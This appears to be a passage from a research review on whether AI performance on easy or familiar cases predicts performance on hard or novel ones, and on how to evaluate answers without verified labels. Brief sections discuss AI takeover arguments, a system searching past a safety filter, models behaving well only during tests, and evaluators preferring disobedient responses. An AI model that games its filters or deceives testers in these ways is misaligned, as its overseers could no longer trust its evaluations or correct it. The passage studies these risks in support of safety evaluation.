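Here a and b are constants for a given pair of test sets, and Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If a is 0.7 and b is 0, a model with 84% accuracy on familiar images would get about 76% on unfamiliar ones, and a model with 98% would get about 92%. Both models lose a predictable amount of accuracy, and the better one stays ahead.

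The fit was often very close. R², which is 1 if every model lies exactly on the line, was 0.996 for a re-created version of the ImageNet test, 0.990 for small images with artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. It was lower for wildlife photographs from cameras in new places: 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models that were not.

This is compatible with the finding that identical training produces models with different weaknesses. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly the same score on familiar cases. A line can predict very well that a model scoring 90% will beat one scoring 70%, and still leave several points of unexplained difference between two models that both score 76%.

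Accuracy on familiar cases does not always predict accuracy on new ones. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in images of breast tissue, using slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were about 95% accurate on familiar slides ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new ones. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and some models apparently coped with this much better than others. In a separate test, the researchers added random noise to each pixel of small images. Accuracy on the original images only partly predicted accuracy on the noisy ones (R² = 0.44), but the relationship was much stronger when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images (R² = 0.93).

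*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found real datasets on which models that did better on familiar cases did worse on unfamiliar ones. On such datasets, a developer who keeps only the models with the best scores on familiar cases will discard the most robust ones. Shortcuts are one likely cause of this pattern. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. The methods failed on datasets divided into groups by a strong but misleading clue, but worked reasonably well when the groups were different categories of object.

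Researchers have to test many models on the unfamiliar images and check their answers before they can draw an accuracy line, so the line can't replace verified hard cases. They can then use it to get a reasonable estimate of how accurate a similar new model will be on those images.

### Does a system have to generalise perfectly?

We can know that a system will make some mistakes on unfamiliar inputs without knowing whether those mistakes will be dangerous. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, made this point in a December 2025 talk responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training gives AI systems strange motives that happen to produce good behaviour in training, and that a sufficiently powerful system with such motives would take over the world.

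Carlsmith thinks an AI's motives may well be strange, but he does not think that disaster follows. Image classifiers also behave strangely, since someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus while a person still sees a gorilla. Yet classifiers do fairly well on most new photographs. In his words, "imperfect generalization doesn't mean catastrophically bad generalization". To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that the system will fail catastrophically on the particular inputs that matter.

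In the essay behind his talk, Carlsmith gives his own version of the two-rules problem. One AI system is motivated by honesty and another by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The two concepts give different answers in some situations, but they may still agree in all the unfamiliar situations the system actually meets. Two people rarely have exactly the same idea of honesty either, and someone who trusts one of them in an unusual situation may reasonably trust the other. Carlsmith also answers the general complaint that too many rules fit any set of training data, arguing that if this ruled out good generalisation, machine learning would work much less well than it does.

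A member of the audience objected that the classifier is a misleading comparison because it only labels the photographs it is given. A more capable AI system might search through a huge number of plans, and a search can find exactly the rare cases that a learned rule gets wrong. Suppose a rule wrongly approves one forbidden plan in 10,000. If the system considers 100 forbidden plans, there is about a 1% chance that the rule approves at least one. If it considers 100,000, this is practically certain. Miller and colleagues found a similar limit in their mathematical model of accuracy lines. The line holds if the change in the data does not depend on the models being tested, but it can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the change.

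Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry about generalisation, but replied that it matters what the system is searching for. Recognising a cat is easier than producing the most cat-like image possible, because the second task pushes the concept of a cat to its limits. He hopes that safety rules can work more like recognition. An honest person rejects lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. A slightly wrong idea of honesty might do little harm when used this way.

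The reply answers only part of the objection. In the example with 100,000 plans, the system pursues some other goal, such as profit, and the rule only filters its plans rather than being something it tries to maximise. The filter still fails if forbidden plans are often the most profitable and the system considers enough of them. Carlsmith acknowledges this difficulty, known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which a system barred from one harmful plan finds a similar one the rule does not cover. He thinks it may be possible to block enough of these neighbours, especially if people also limit what the system can do. But he accepts that strange motives make behaviour harder to predict, that the standard must be far higher when a mistake could be catastrophic, and that a system deliberately behaving well during tests would undermine the evidence. He wants researchers to test how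 far good behaviour carries over.

### Which inference is justified?

If easy cases leave the odds unchanged, the tester needs another basis for the starting odds, and the best one is a record of how well similar systems handled similar jumps in difficulty. Suppose testers have checked 20 earlier sign-reading systems that did well on clear signs, and 18 of them also did well in fog. The tester can then reasonably start with odds of about 9 to 1 that the next system of the same kind will do well in fog. If it gets nine of the ten hard signs right, and the figures of 90% and 50% still apply, the odds rise to about 360 to 1.

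Success on easy cases is good evidence about hard ones only if the jump to the hard cases is comparable, in kind as well as in size, to jumps the system has already handled. *Broadening the training set for alignment* uses the example of a system that learns to recognise forks. If the training data contains forks with three and five prongs, a fork with four is new but lies between familiar cases. A fork with six prongs is a small step outside them. A wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table, is unfamiliar in several ways. Similarly, if a system has read signs reliably at visibilities of 200, 100 and 50 metres, it will probably manage at 45. Those tests are weak evidence of how it will perform in snow, or at a visibility of 10 metres, where the digits may no longer be visible in the image.

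Whether a jump is comparable also depends on what might go wrong. For the tissue slides, success at one new hospital is weak evidence of success at the next, so the record should cover several. If the worry is that a system has learned to repeat its labellers' mistakes, the record must include cases the labellers got wrong. If the system will search through many plans when it is used, the test should include cases that someone found by searching hard for failures.

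When there is no such record, the system should usually ask for help. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and now finds a vase in the way. Its training did not cover whether it may break the vase. But the system may not detect that its situation is new. In the game with the moved coin, several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. So people need to decide in advance which kinds of case the system should hand over, instead of relying on it to recognise them.

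## What happens when language models go from easy to hard tasks?

Researchers use the term "easy-to-hard generalisation" for skill that carries over from easy cases to harder ones. Studies that train language models on easy questions and test them on hard ones seem to contradict each other. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that training on easy questions improved answers to hard ones almost as much as training on hard questions did. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that the benefit usually shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and that training sometimes made answers worse.

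Some of the confusion comes from mixing up two questions: whether training on easy cases improves performance on hard ones, which matters to developers, and whether a good score on easy cases predicts a good score on hard ones, which matters to testers. Suppose training on easy questions raises a model's score on hard questions from 30% to 40%, as much as training on hard questions would have. If the model now gets 95% of easy questions right, a tester who expects a similar score on hard ones will still be badly wrong.

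### The case for training on easy questions

Hase and colleagues wanted to know how to train a model for questions so difficult that people struggle to label them correctly. They used four sets of questions with known answers: school science (ARC), high-school and college science and maths (MMLU), general knowledge (StrategyQA) and school maths (GSM8K). In the main experiment, they put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, and then asked it hard questions. They compared easy examples, hard examples and no examples using a measure called the supervision gap recovered:

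(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) ÷ (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none).

If the model answers 50% of hard questions correctly with no examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard examples, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones.

The measured figures ranged from 70% to 100%, but some are very imprecise. The estimate was 96%, give or take 10 points, for ARC questions sorted by school grade, 97%, give or take 59, for MMLU, and 72%, give or take 93, for StrategyQA. Given the margins on the last two, easy examples could be far less useful than hard ones. The benefit also shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college-level test questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

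Easy training data can be a better choice than hard data because it is cheaper and people label it more accurately. On MMLU, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

A few examples probably can't teach a model much science or arithmetic. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has. On GSM8K as a whole, Llama-2-70B's accuracy rose from 4.8% with no examples to 56.2% with eight. Part of such a jump may come from learning the answer format, but that does not seem to explain everything. When the researchers tried trivially simple examples in the same format on two of the datasets, accuracy still depended on how difficult the examples were.

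### Do models that judge answers generalise better?

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested whether a model that evaluates answers generalizes better from easy problems to hard ones than a model that produces them. They trained both kinds of model on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and tested them on all five.

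The other model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the evaluator scored the steps of each one. Each solution then counted as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the evaluator's score. This beat a simple majority vote, especially on levels 4 and 5. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters got 52.5% of the test problems right. A similar method helped with programming. When an evaluator trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs, the share of problems solved rose from 6% to about 11% at interview level, but only from 1% to 3% at competition level.

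Sun and colleagues also trained the model that writes solutions by rewarding it for solutions the evaluator scored highly. Their best small model reached 34.0% on the whole test, slightly above the previous record of 33.0% for a model trained on all five levels. Most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more correct answers out of roughly 260. The voting results are much better evidence that evaluators generalise well.

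Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) had already found reason for caution about evaluators in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They trained models to pick the better of two responses to an instruction, then tested them on 69 changes of subject, difficulty or style. After training on easy visual puzzles, a model with 30 billion parameters got about 75% of much harder ones right, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained to judge Python programs got 84% on questions about American history.

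These scores were misleading. When an instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it, models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. Across all the tests, the 30-billion-parameter model chose the correct response 66% of the time, but it chose the response that was more predictable to the original language model 70% of the time. Good responses are usually more predictable, so the model may have learned a shortcut related to predictability. Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the most difficult changes into a benchmark, and even the best training method scored near or below chance on six of them.

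### Letting models decide which questions are hard

All three groups relied mainly on human ideas of difficulty, such as school grades. Kordi and colleagues instead measured how hard each question was for language models. They used published results on six datasets: ARC, GSM8K, the hardest level of MATH, and three broader tests of knowledge and reasoning called MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR. Each dataset had results from 4,354 to 5,870 models.

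To turn these results into difficulty scores, they used item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people answering them at the same time. They chose its simplest version, the Rasch model, which gives the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ)),

where θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. Only the difference between the two matters. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of being right. If its ability is two units above the difficulty, the chance is 88%, and if it is two units below, the chance is 12%. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the full table of right and wrong answers. When every model has answered every question, sorting the questions by β gives the same order as sorting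 them by the share of models that got them right.

The order of difficulty barely changed when it was estimated from a random quarter of the models. It also held for two newer Qwen3 models that were not used in the estimates, as their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest.

Wrong labels often turn up among the hardest cases in a benchmark, so Kordi and colleagues checked samples of the hardest questions and found no sign of systematic mistakes. In GSM8K, for example, they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of the hardest group.

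The researchers then divided each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They trained a model on one bin and compared its accuracy on the other nine before and after this training. They repeated this for every bin, using seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Training usually helped most on bins close to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, a Qwen model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but much worse from about the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. When the training and test bins were far enough apart, accuracy often fell below its level before training, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. On BBH, for example, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones. A developer who trains and tests only on very hard problems might therefore miss a decline on simple ones.

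Training on ARC made almost no difference anywhere. Training on GSM8K helped the Qwen models moderately in several bins but did little for the Llama models.

Difficulty may not explain every loss. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model got worse, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models. This suggests that imitating an unfamiliar style of answer can by itself make a model worse. Some of the losses on other datasets may have the same cause, although style alone would not obviously make the losses grow with the gap in difficulty.

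### What is hard for people and what is hard for models

The difficulty scores were only weakly related to most human measures of difficulty. A third-grade science question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving (it speeds up) was in the hardest bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harmful effects of a dam was in the easiest bin.

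Most rank correlations between human measures of difficulty and model difficulty were between −0.3 and 0.3. The number of reasoning steps predicted model difficulty fairly well on GSM8K (0.49) but not on MATH (−0.08). Longer answers went with harder questions on MATH (0.56) and with slightly easier ones on MMLU-Pro (−0.28). A tester who picks hard cases by a single rule, such as the number of steps, may therefore get a useful set on one benchmark and an almost random one on another.

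Human measures of difficulty can still help predict a model's average accuracy. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as questions got harder by almost every human measure they tried. This is compatible with a weak correlation, because average accuracy can fall from one grade to the next while accuracy on individual questions varies widely within each grade. Correlations also tend to be weaker when the range of difficulty is narrow, and the MATH questions in Kordi and colleagues' study all came from the top difficulty level.

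### Why the training results differ

Kordi and colleagues think that earlier studies overestimated generalisation because they sorted questions by human difficulty. A training set that is easy for people may contain many questions that are hard for models, so the model still gets some practice on hard questions. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Hase and colleagues also sorted questions by how well smaller models handled them, and training on easy examples still closed most of the gap.

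The studies also differ in how finely they measured the gap in difficulty. Hase and colleagues mostly compared two or three broad levels, while Kordi and colleagues used ten. Two levels are too few to distinguish a modest jump in difficulty from a huge one. Both studies found that the benefit shrinks as the gap grows, as it did when Hase and colleagues replaced eighth-grade examples with third-grade ones.

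The two studies also report different quantities. Suppose a model gets 60% of hard questions right before training and 61% afterwards, whether it trained on easy questions or hard ones. By Hase and colleagues' measure, training on easy questions recovered 100% of the gain from training on hard ones. By Kordi and colleagues' measure, the model gained one point, which looks like almost no generalisation. Small gains were also more likely in Kordi and colleagues' study because its models already had general training in following instructions. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model without that training, so a few examples could make a large difference.

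Finally, the training was different. Examples in a prompt leave a model unchanged, while Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of its parameters over five passes through the data, which can overwrite useful skills. More recent work suggests that the training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method improved performance on the larger problems except plain fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate solved examples. Reinforcement learning worked best. But when the same procedures were presented in a different form, the training helped very little or did harm.

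*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports another success for reinforcement learning. A small model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with three turns could also solve some scrambled with four or five. This is a small increase in difficulty, and every cube follows the same rules, so the result is compatible with the decline that Kordi and colleagues found over larger increases.

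The safest choice for a developer is probably to train on problems of mixed difficulty. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared models that learned maths from a stronger model and found that those trained only on very easy or very hard problems generally did worse than those trained on a varied set.

### When something stands out more than the truth

In ordinary benchmarks, right and wrong answers often have few obvious differences besides correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested less convenient conditions. They studied methods for getting a language model to judge whether a statement is true when nobody can label the hard statements. Some of these methods learn from labeled easy statements, and others use no labels.

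Many of the methods use a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the numbers inside a language model into a truth score. The easy-to-hard probe learned from true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, presents each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and looks for a formula that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Truth can produce such scores, but so can other features, such as whether the answer agrees with somebody mentioned in the prompt. A third method, bootstrapped prompting, has the model label some examples and then uses those labeled examples in the next round of prompts.

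The first challenge was a feature that stood out more than the truth. The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem, and the prompt said that a professor favoured one of the two, which was picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

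When the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions combined many probes, each of which picked up a different prominent feature of the data, but these combinations did not solve the problem in general. In a similar test, the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, and the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the comment's toxicity at least as closely as its explicitness.

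The second challenge was unbalanced training data. The task was to tell sequences of harmless computer commands from sequences that downloaded and ran malicious software. In practice, nearly all the available examples would be harmless, so the researchers used training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% harmless. They measured the chance that a method rated a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With 99% or 100% harmless examples, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. The imbalance didn't affect this probe because it was trained on comparing numbers, not on the command data. It scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with a model of 8 billion.

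When trained only on incorrect maths solutions, contrast-consistent search did about as well as with a balanced set, or slightly better, which the researchers had not expected. It did much worse when trained only on correct solutions.

The third challenge was questions without a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what should be done, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in the middle to the political claims. They measured this with

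relative confidence = ½Var(G) ÷ [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²],

where G stands for the scores on maths, P for the scores on political claims, Var for how widely the scores are spread, and μ for their average. If a method treats the two kinds of claim alike, the result is 50%. If all the political claims get the same score, in the middle of the maths scores, it is 100%.

Every method that learned from easy statements or from no labels scored below 60%, even though some of them separated right from wrong maths solutions well. If the political and maths scores have the same average, a result of 60% means that the political scores are spread about 80% as widely as the maths scores. Bootstrapped prompting was good at maths but also gave confident verdicts on political claims. Contrast-consistent search was partly just separating maths from politics. A probe trained on labelled maths solutions,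 and on political claims marked as halfway between true and false, handled the mixture well. The model therefore contained the information needed to do this, but the methods without those labels did not extract it.

These tests are limited because none of the methods let the model reason before answering or involved retraining the model itself. Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that a mixture of school maths and political opinion is unrealistic. But people will ask an advice system both factual questions and questions of value, and they could not tell from the high confidence of one of these methods which kind they had asked.

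### Does an easy score predict a hard one?

Sun and colleagues report results for easy and hard problems separately, which also helps with the tester's question. The table shows some of their smaller models, all with 7 billion parameters. PRM800K and MetaMath are collections of worked solutions written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

| Worked solutions used | Further training | Easy problems correct | Hard problems correct |
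|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, levels 1–3 | None | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PRM800K, levels 1–3 | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath, levels 1–3 | None | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath, all levels | None | 51.7% | 13.7% |
| MetaMath, levels 1–3 | Preference training (DPO) | 49.6% | 10.7% |
| MetaMath, levels 1–3 | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The highest easy score is nearly double the lowest, while the hard scores all fall between about 11% and 16%. The model with the lowest hard score beats three of the others on easy problems. Some of the hard scores differ by only a few problems, which may be due to chance. A wider range of models would probably show a clearer relationship, as it did for the image classifiers in Miller and colleagues' study. But someone choosing among these six models would learn little from their easy scores about which is best at hard problems.

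Clymer and colleagues found something similar when they compared training methods. When the training and test examples were of the same kind, a standard method, LoRA, was 94% accurate and a simpler one, mass mean shift, was 86% accurate. But on the 15 difficult changes, mass mean shift improved on an untrained baseline by 12 points and LoRA by only 4, out of a possible maximum of about 48. Accuracy on examples of the same kind better predicted performance on the difficult changes among methods that, like mass mean shift, read the answer from the model's internal numbers.

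Researchers can measure how much accuracy drops on harder tasks. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) defines the generalisation gap as average accuracy at the difficulty levels used in training minus average accuracy at harder levels. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaces each of the 23 tasks in BBH with a much harder one that requires similar reasoning, so researchers can compare accuracy on easier and harder tasks across different skills.

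A high score on hard questions doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. They rated each question's difficulty by how likely people thought an average person was to get it wrong. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but models were rarely reliable even on the easiest questions. The one exception was GPT-4 on easy science questions, where it was almost perfect. No Llama model got 60% of the easiest questions right in any area. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Newer models were also less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

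Yang, Zhang and colleagues made the comparison more exact in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* by pairing each question with a strictly harder one. They too found that models sometimes solved the harder question but failed the easier one.

There is less evidence about later models, and it is mixed. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks reports that most models still failed one simple reasoning question in 2026, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. A single question shows that such failures still happen, but not how common they are. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found almost perfect scores, and most of the remaining errors were on questions that involved probability or changing scientific knowledge. Models from different companies gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. The error rates from 2024 are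 therefore a poor guide to current models, and in some subjects errors on easy questions may be nearly gone. Some easy questions are still worth including in a test, since they take little effort to verify and a failure on one is likely to surprise users.

### All of these studies needed verified hard answers

Hase, Sun, Clymer, Kordi, Canavan and their colleagues could measure performance on hard questions only because the answers were already known. Kordi and colleagues needed the answers both to estimate each question's difficulty and to score the trained models. Hase and colleagues note that their results may not extend to questions nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

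Some studies used verified answers in their methods as well as in scoring. Sun and colleagues trained only on answers to easy problems, but they chose which version of each model to keep by testing the versions on problems from all five levels. Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to decide which end of an unlabelled probe's scale meant "true". This help was small, but a developer with no verified hard answers wouldn't have it.

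Hase et al. and Kordi et al. also could not rule out that the test questions and answers were in their models' earlier training data. If so, the easy examples may have prompted a model to recall answers to the hard questions instead of generalising.

Even a few verified hard cases can be valuable. In several of Clymer and colleagues' tests, including 6 difficult examples among the 650 used for training mostly corrected a model that had otherwise learned the wrong rule. In another test, the training examples favored shorter responses, and the model kept preferring them even when a tenth of the examples contradicted this. Only a test on verified cases could show whether the correction had worked. Canavan and colleagues worry most about tasks where such a test is impossible, such as detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways people would not notice. A method could fail at this for a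 long time before anyone found out.

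## What can replace a verified answer where none exists?

People want to use AI systems on questions that nobody can yet answer, such as whether a proposed experiment will work or whether a huge program has a hidden flaw. A tester can't mark the system's answers right or wrong, but can collect indirect evidence, for example by asking how confident the system is, checking whether other systems agree, or looking for contradictions between its answers. People can also judge the answers with another model's help, or search them for specific mistakes.

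Each of these substitutes measures something other than correctness and relies on an assumption that connects the two. Researchers can test that assumption by applying the substitute to questions with known answers.

### The system's own confidence

The simplest substitute is to use a system's average stated confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. This works if the system is well calibrated on the cases in question, but good calibration on familiar cases doesn't guarantee that. When a driving system is 90% confident, it may read 90% of clear signs correctly but only 60% of foggy ones. The eye-disease system that D'Amour and colleagues tested had a similar problem with a new type of camera.

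Even if a model's confidence scores are inaccurate, low confidence may still help identify the answers most likely to be wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with JEV, a cheap commercial model that gives a verdict and a probability for each option but no explanation. They used it to judge other models' answers, often by choosing the better of two. When the two answers had a similar style, JEV was less confident in a random wrong verdict than in a random right one 84% of the time (chance is 50%). This fell to 76% when the worse answer was more elaborately written. On prose without a reference text for comparison, every language model they tested was close to chance but still confident.

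JEV's confidence became much more useful once the researchers had some verified answers from the collections it was judging. They tested JEV on two new collections of questions and used 100 labelled examples from each to decide how confident JEV had to be before they accepted its verdict. Less confident cases went to GPT-6 Astra, a stronger and far more expensive model. On 570 further pairs, JEV alone was 14 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. The combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly, but had to send it 74% of the pairs to do so.

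Many models give an answer even when they don't know it. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The rate measures how often, among the questions a model doesn't get right, it guesses wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its figures are not directly comparable with those. Its lowest rate is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini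 4 Argon at high effort.

The most accurate model is not the one that guesses least. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

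Artificial Analysis could count the wrong guesses only because it had the correct answers. On questions without known answers, a user can see how often a model declines to answer, but not how many of its other answers are guesses.

### Agreement between systems

Under the right conditions, a tester can work out how accurate two judges are just from how often they agree. Suppose they answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions on which they agree is

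a² + (1 − a)².

If two judges are equally accurate and make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, agreement on 82% of the questions would fit an accuracy of 90%, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. An accuracy of 10% would fit equally well, so the tester must also assume that the judges are right more often than not.

Latent class models extend this idea to more judges, or to repeated answers from one judge. The "latent class" is the true answer, which nobody observes. A computer estimates the judges' error rates and the share of questions whose true answer is yes by finding the values that best explain the pattern of votes. The rate of wrongly accepting answers can differ from the rate of wrongly rejecting them.

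The calculation fails if the judges share mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of the questions, and both are wrong on the same 15%. They then disagree on only 10%, and the formula above gives an error rate of about 5% instead of 20%.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much this matters when a tester asks the same model repeatedly. They took 150 responses to reasoning problems from a benchmark called VerifyBench and 100 from a harder version, VerifyBench-Hard. People had already marked each response right or wrong. Seven fairly small models judged every response ten times under each of three prompts, one of which withheld the correct answer, so the model had to solve the problem itself. This gave 42 combinations of model, prompt and response set.

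An AI model that misjudged a response once usually misjudged it nearly every time. A standard latent class model assumes the ten verdicts are independent, so it counts this consistency as evidence of accuracy. It underestimated the AI models' errors in all 42 combinations, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted responses never contained the true rate.

The effective number of independent verdicts is

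N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of verdicts and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. If ρ is 0, the verdicts are independent, and if it is 1, they are always the same. For one of the larger models, Qwen3-32B, ρ was 0.717 on VerifyBench with the standard prompt, so ten verdicts were worth about 1.3 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.717, or about 1.4.

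Zhang and Martinez's remedy is a "beta-binomial" model. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong responses on average. It may have a 10% chance of accepting each one, or it may always accept the same tenth and reject the rest. The standard model allows only the first pattern. The beta-binomial model gives each response its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a flexible curve called a beta distribution. The parameter ρ sets how widely those chances vary.

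On VerifyBench, the new model's intervals contained the true rate of wrongly accepted responses in 19 of 21 combinations, but they averaged 53 percentage points wide, too wide to be very informative. On VerifyBench-Hard, they contained it in only 12 of 21. Most of these failures came from the prompt without the correct answer, so the method did worst in the study's closest approximation to a question nobody can answer. Under that prompt, all seven models accepted wrong responses from the harder set at least as often as right ones, so the assumption that judges are better than chance was false. The sample had only about 24 right responses, so the exact rates are uncertain.

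In those seven combinations, the estimated share of right responses was off by 27 percentage points on average. Revealing the true labels of a tenth of the responses reduced this error to 4 points. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose labelled samples with nearly the same mix of right and wrong responses as the whole set. Even with the labels, the method was not good at telling which individual responses were right.

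### Juries of different models

Using different models instead of asking one model repeatedly does not ensure that their mistakes are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a jury of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula above, nine votes were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones.

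The majority verdict of the nine-model jury was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. On a second set of questions, the best single model beat the jury by 84.2% to 77.7%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including a latent class method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury and independent judges.

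Kohli's figures may exaggerate how often the models make the same mistakes. A third of the questions were the ones on which the 100 people disagreed most, so some of the models' "errors" there may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But other studies have also found that models share mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three other models gave the same wrong answer as JEV in 82 of 83 cases where JEV was confidently wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent. It also predicted the accuracy of single-model juries to within 2 percentage points once it accounted for the correlation between errors.

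A jury of models can still help when its members look for mistakes instead of just voting. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 competition maths solutions in which people had marked the wrong steps. Each juror listed the flaws it found, with the step and the evidence for each. Then either one model merged the lists or the jurors debated them. The score combined how many of the wrong steps a judge found with how many of the right steps it left alone. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a freely available model, beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, although a single copy scored lower than each of them.

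This jury probably did better than Kohli's because of the nature of the task. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step but missed over a third of the wrong steps, and combining jurors helped mainly by catching these errors. A juror that spots a flaw can point it out to the others, whereas in a simple vote the others would outvote it. Even so, a single stronger model, GPT-5.4, scored 83.9, apparently slightly above the jury of three.

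### Consistency

If a system gives two incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, and a tester can know this without knowing the right answer. Li and colleagues showed JEV 1,850 pairs of responses twice, in opposite orders, and it changed its choice on 95 pairs. If one response in each pair really is better, at least 95 of the 3,700 verdicts are wrong, a minimum error rate of about 2.6% on these pairs.

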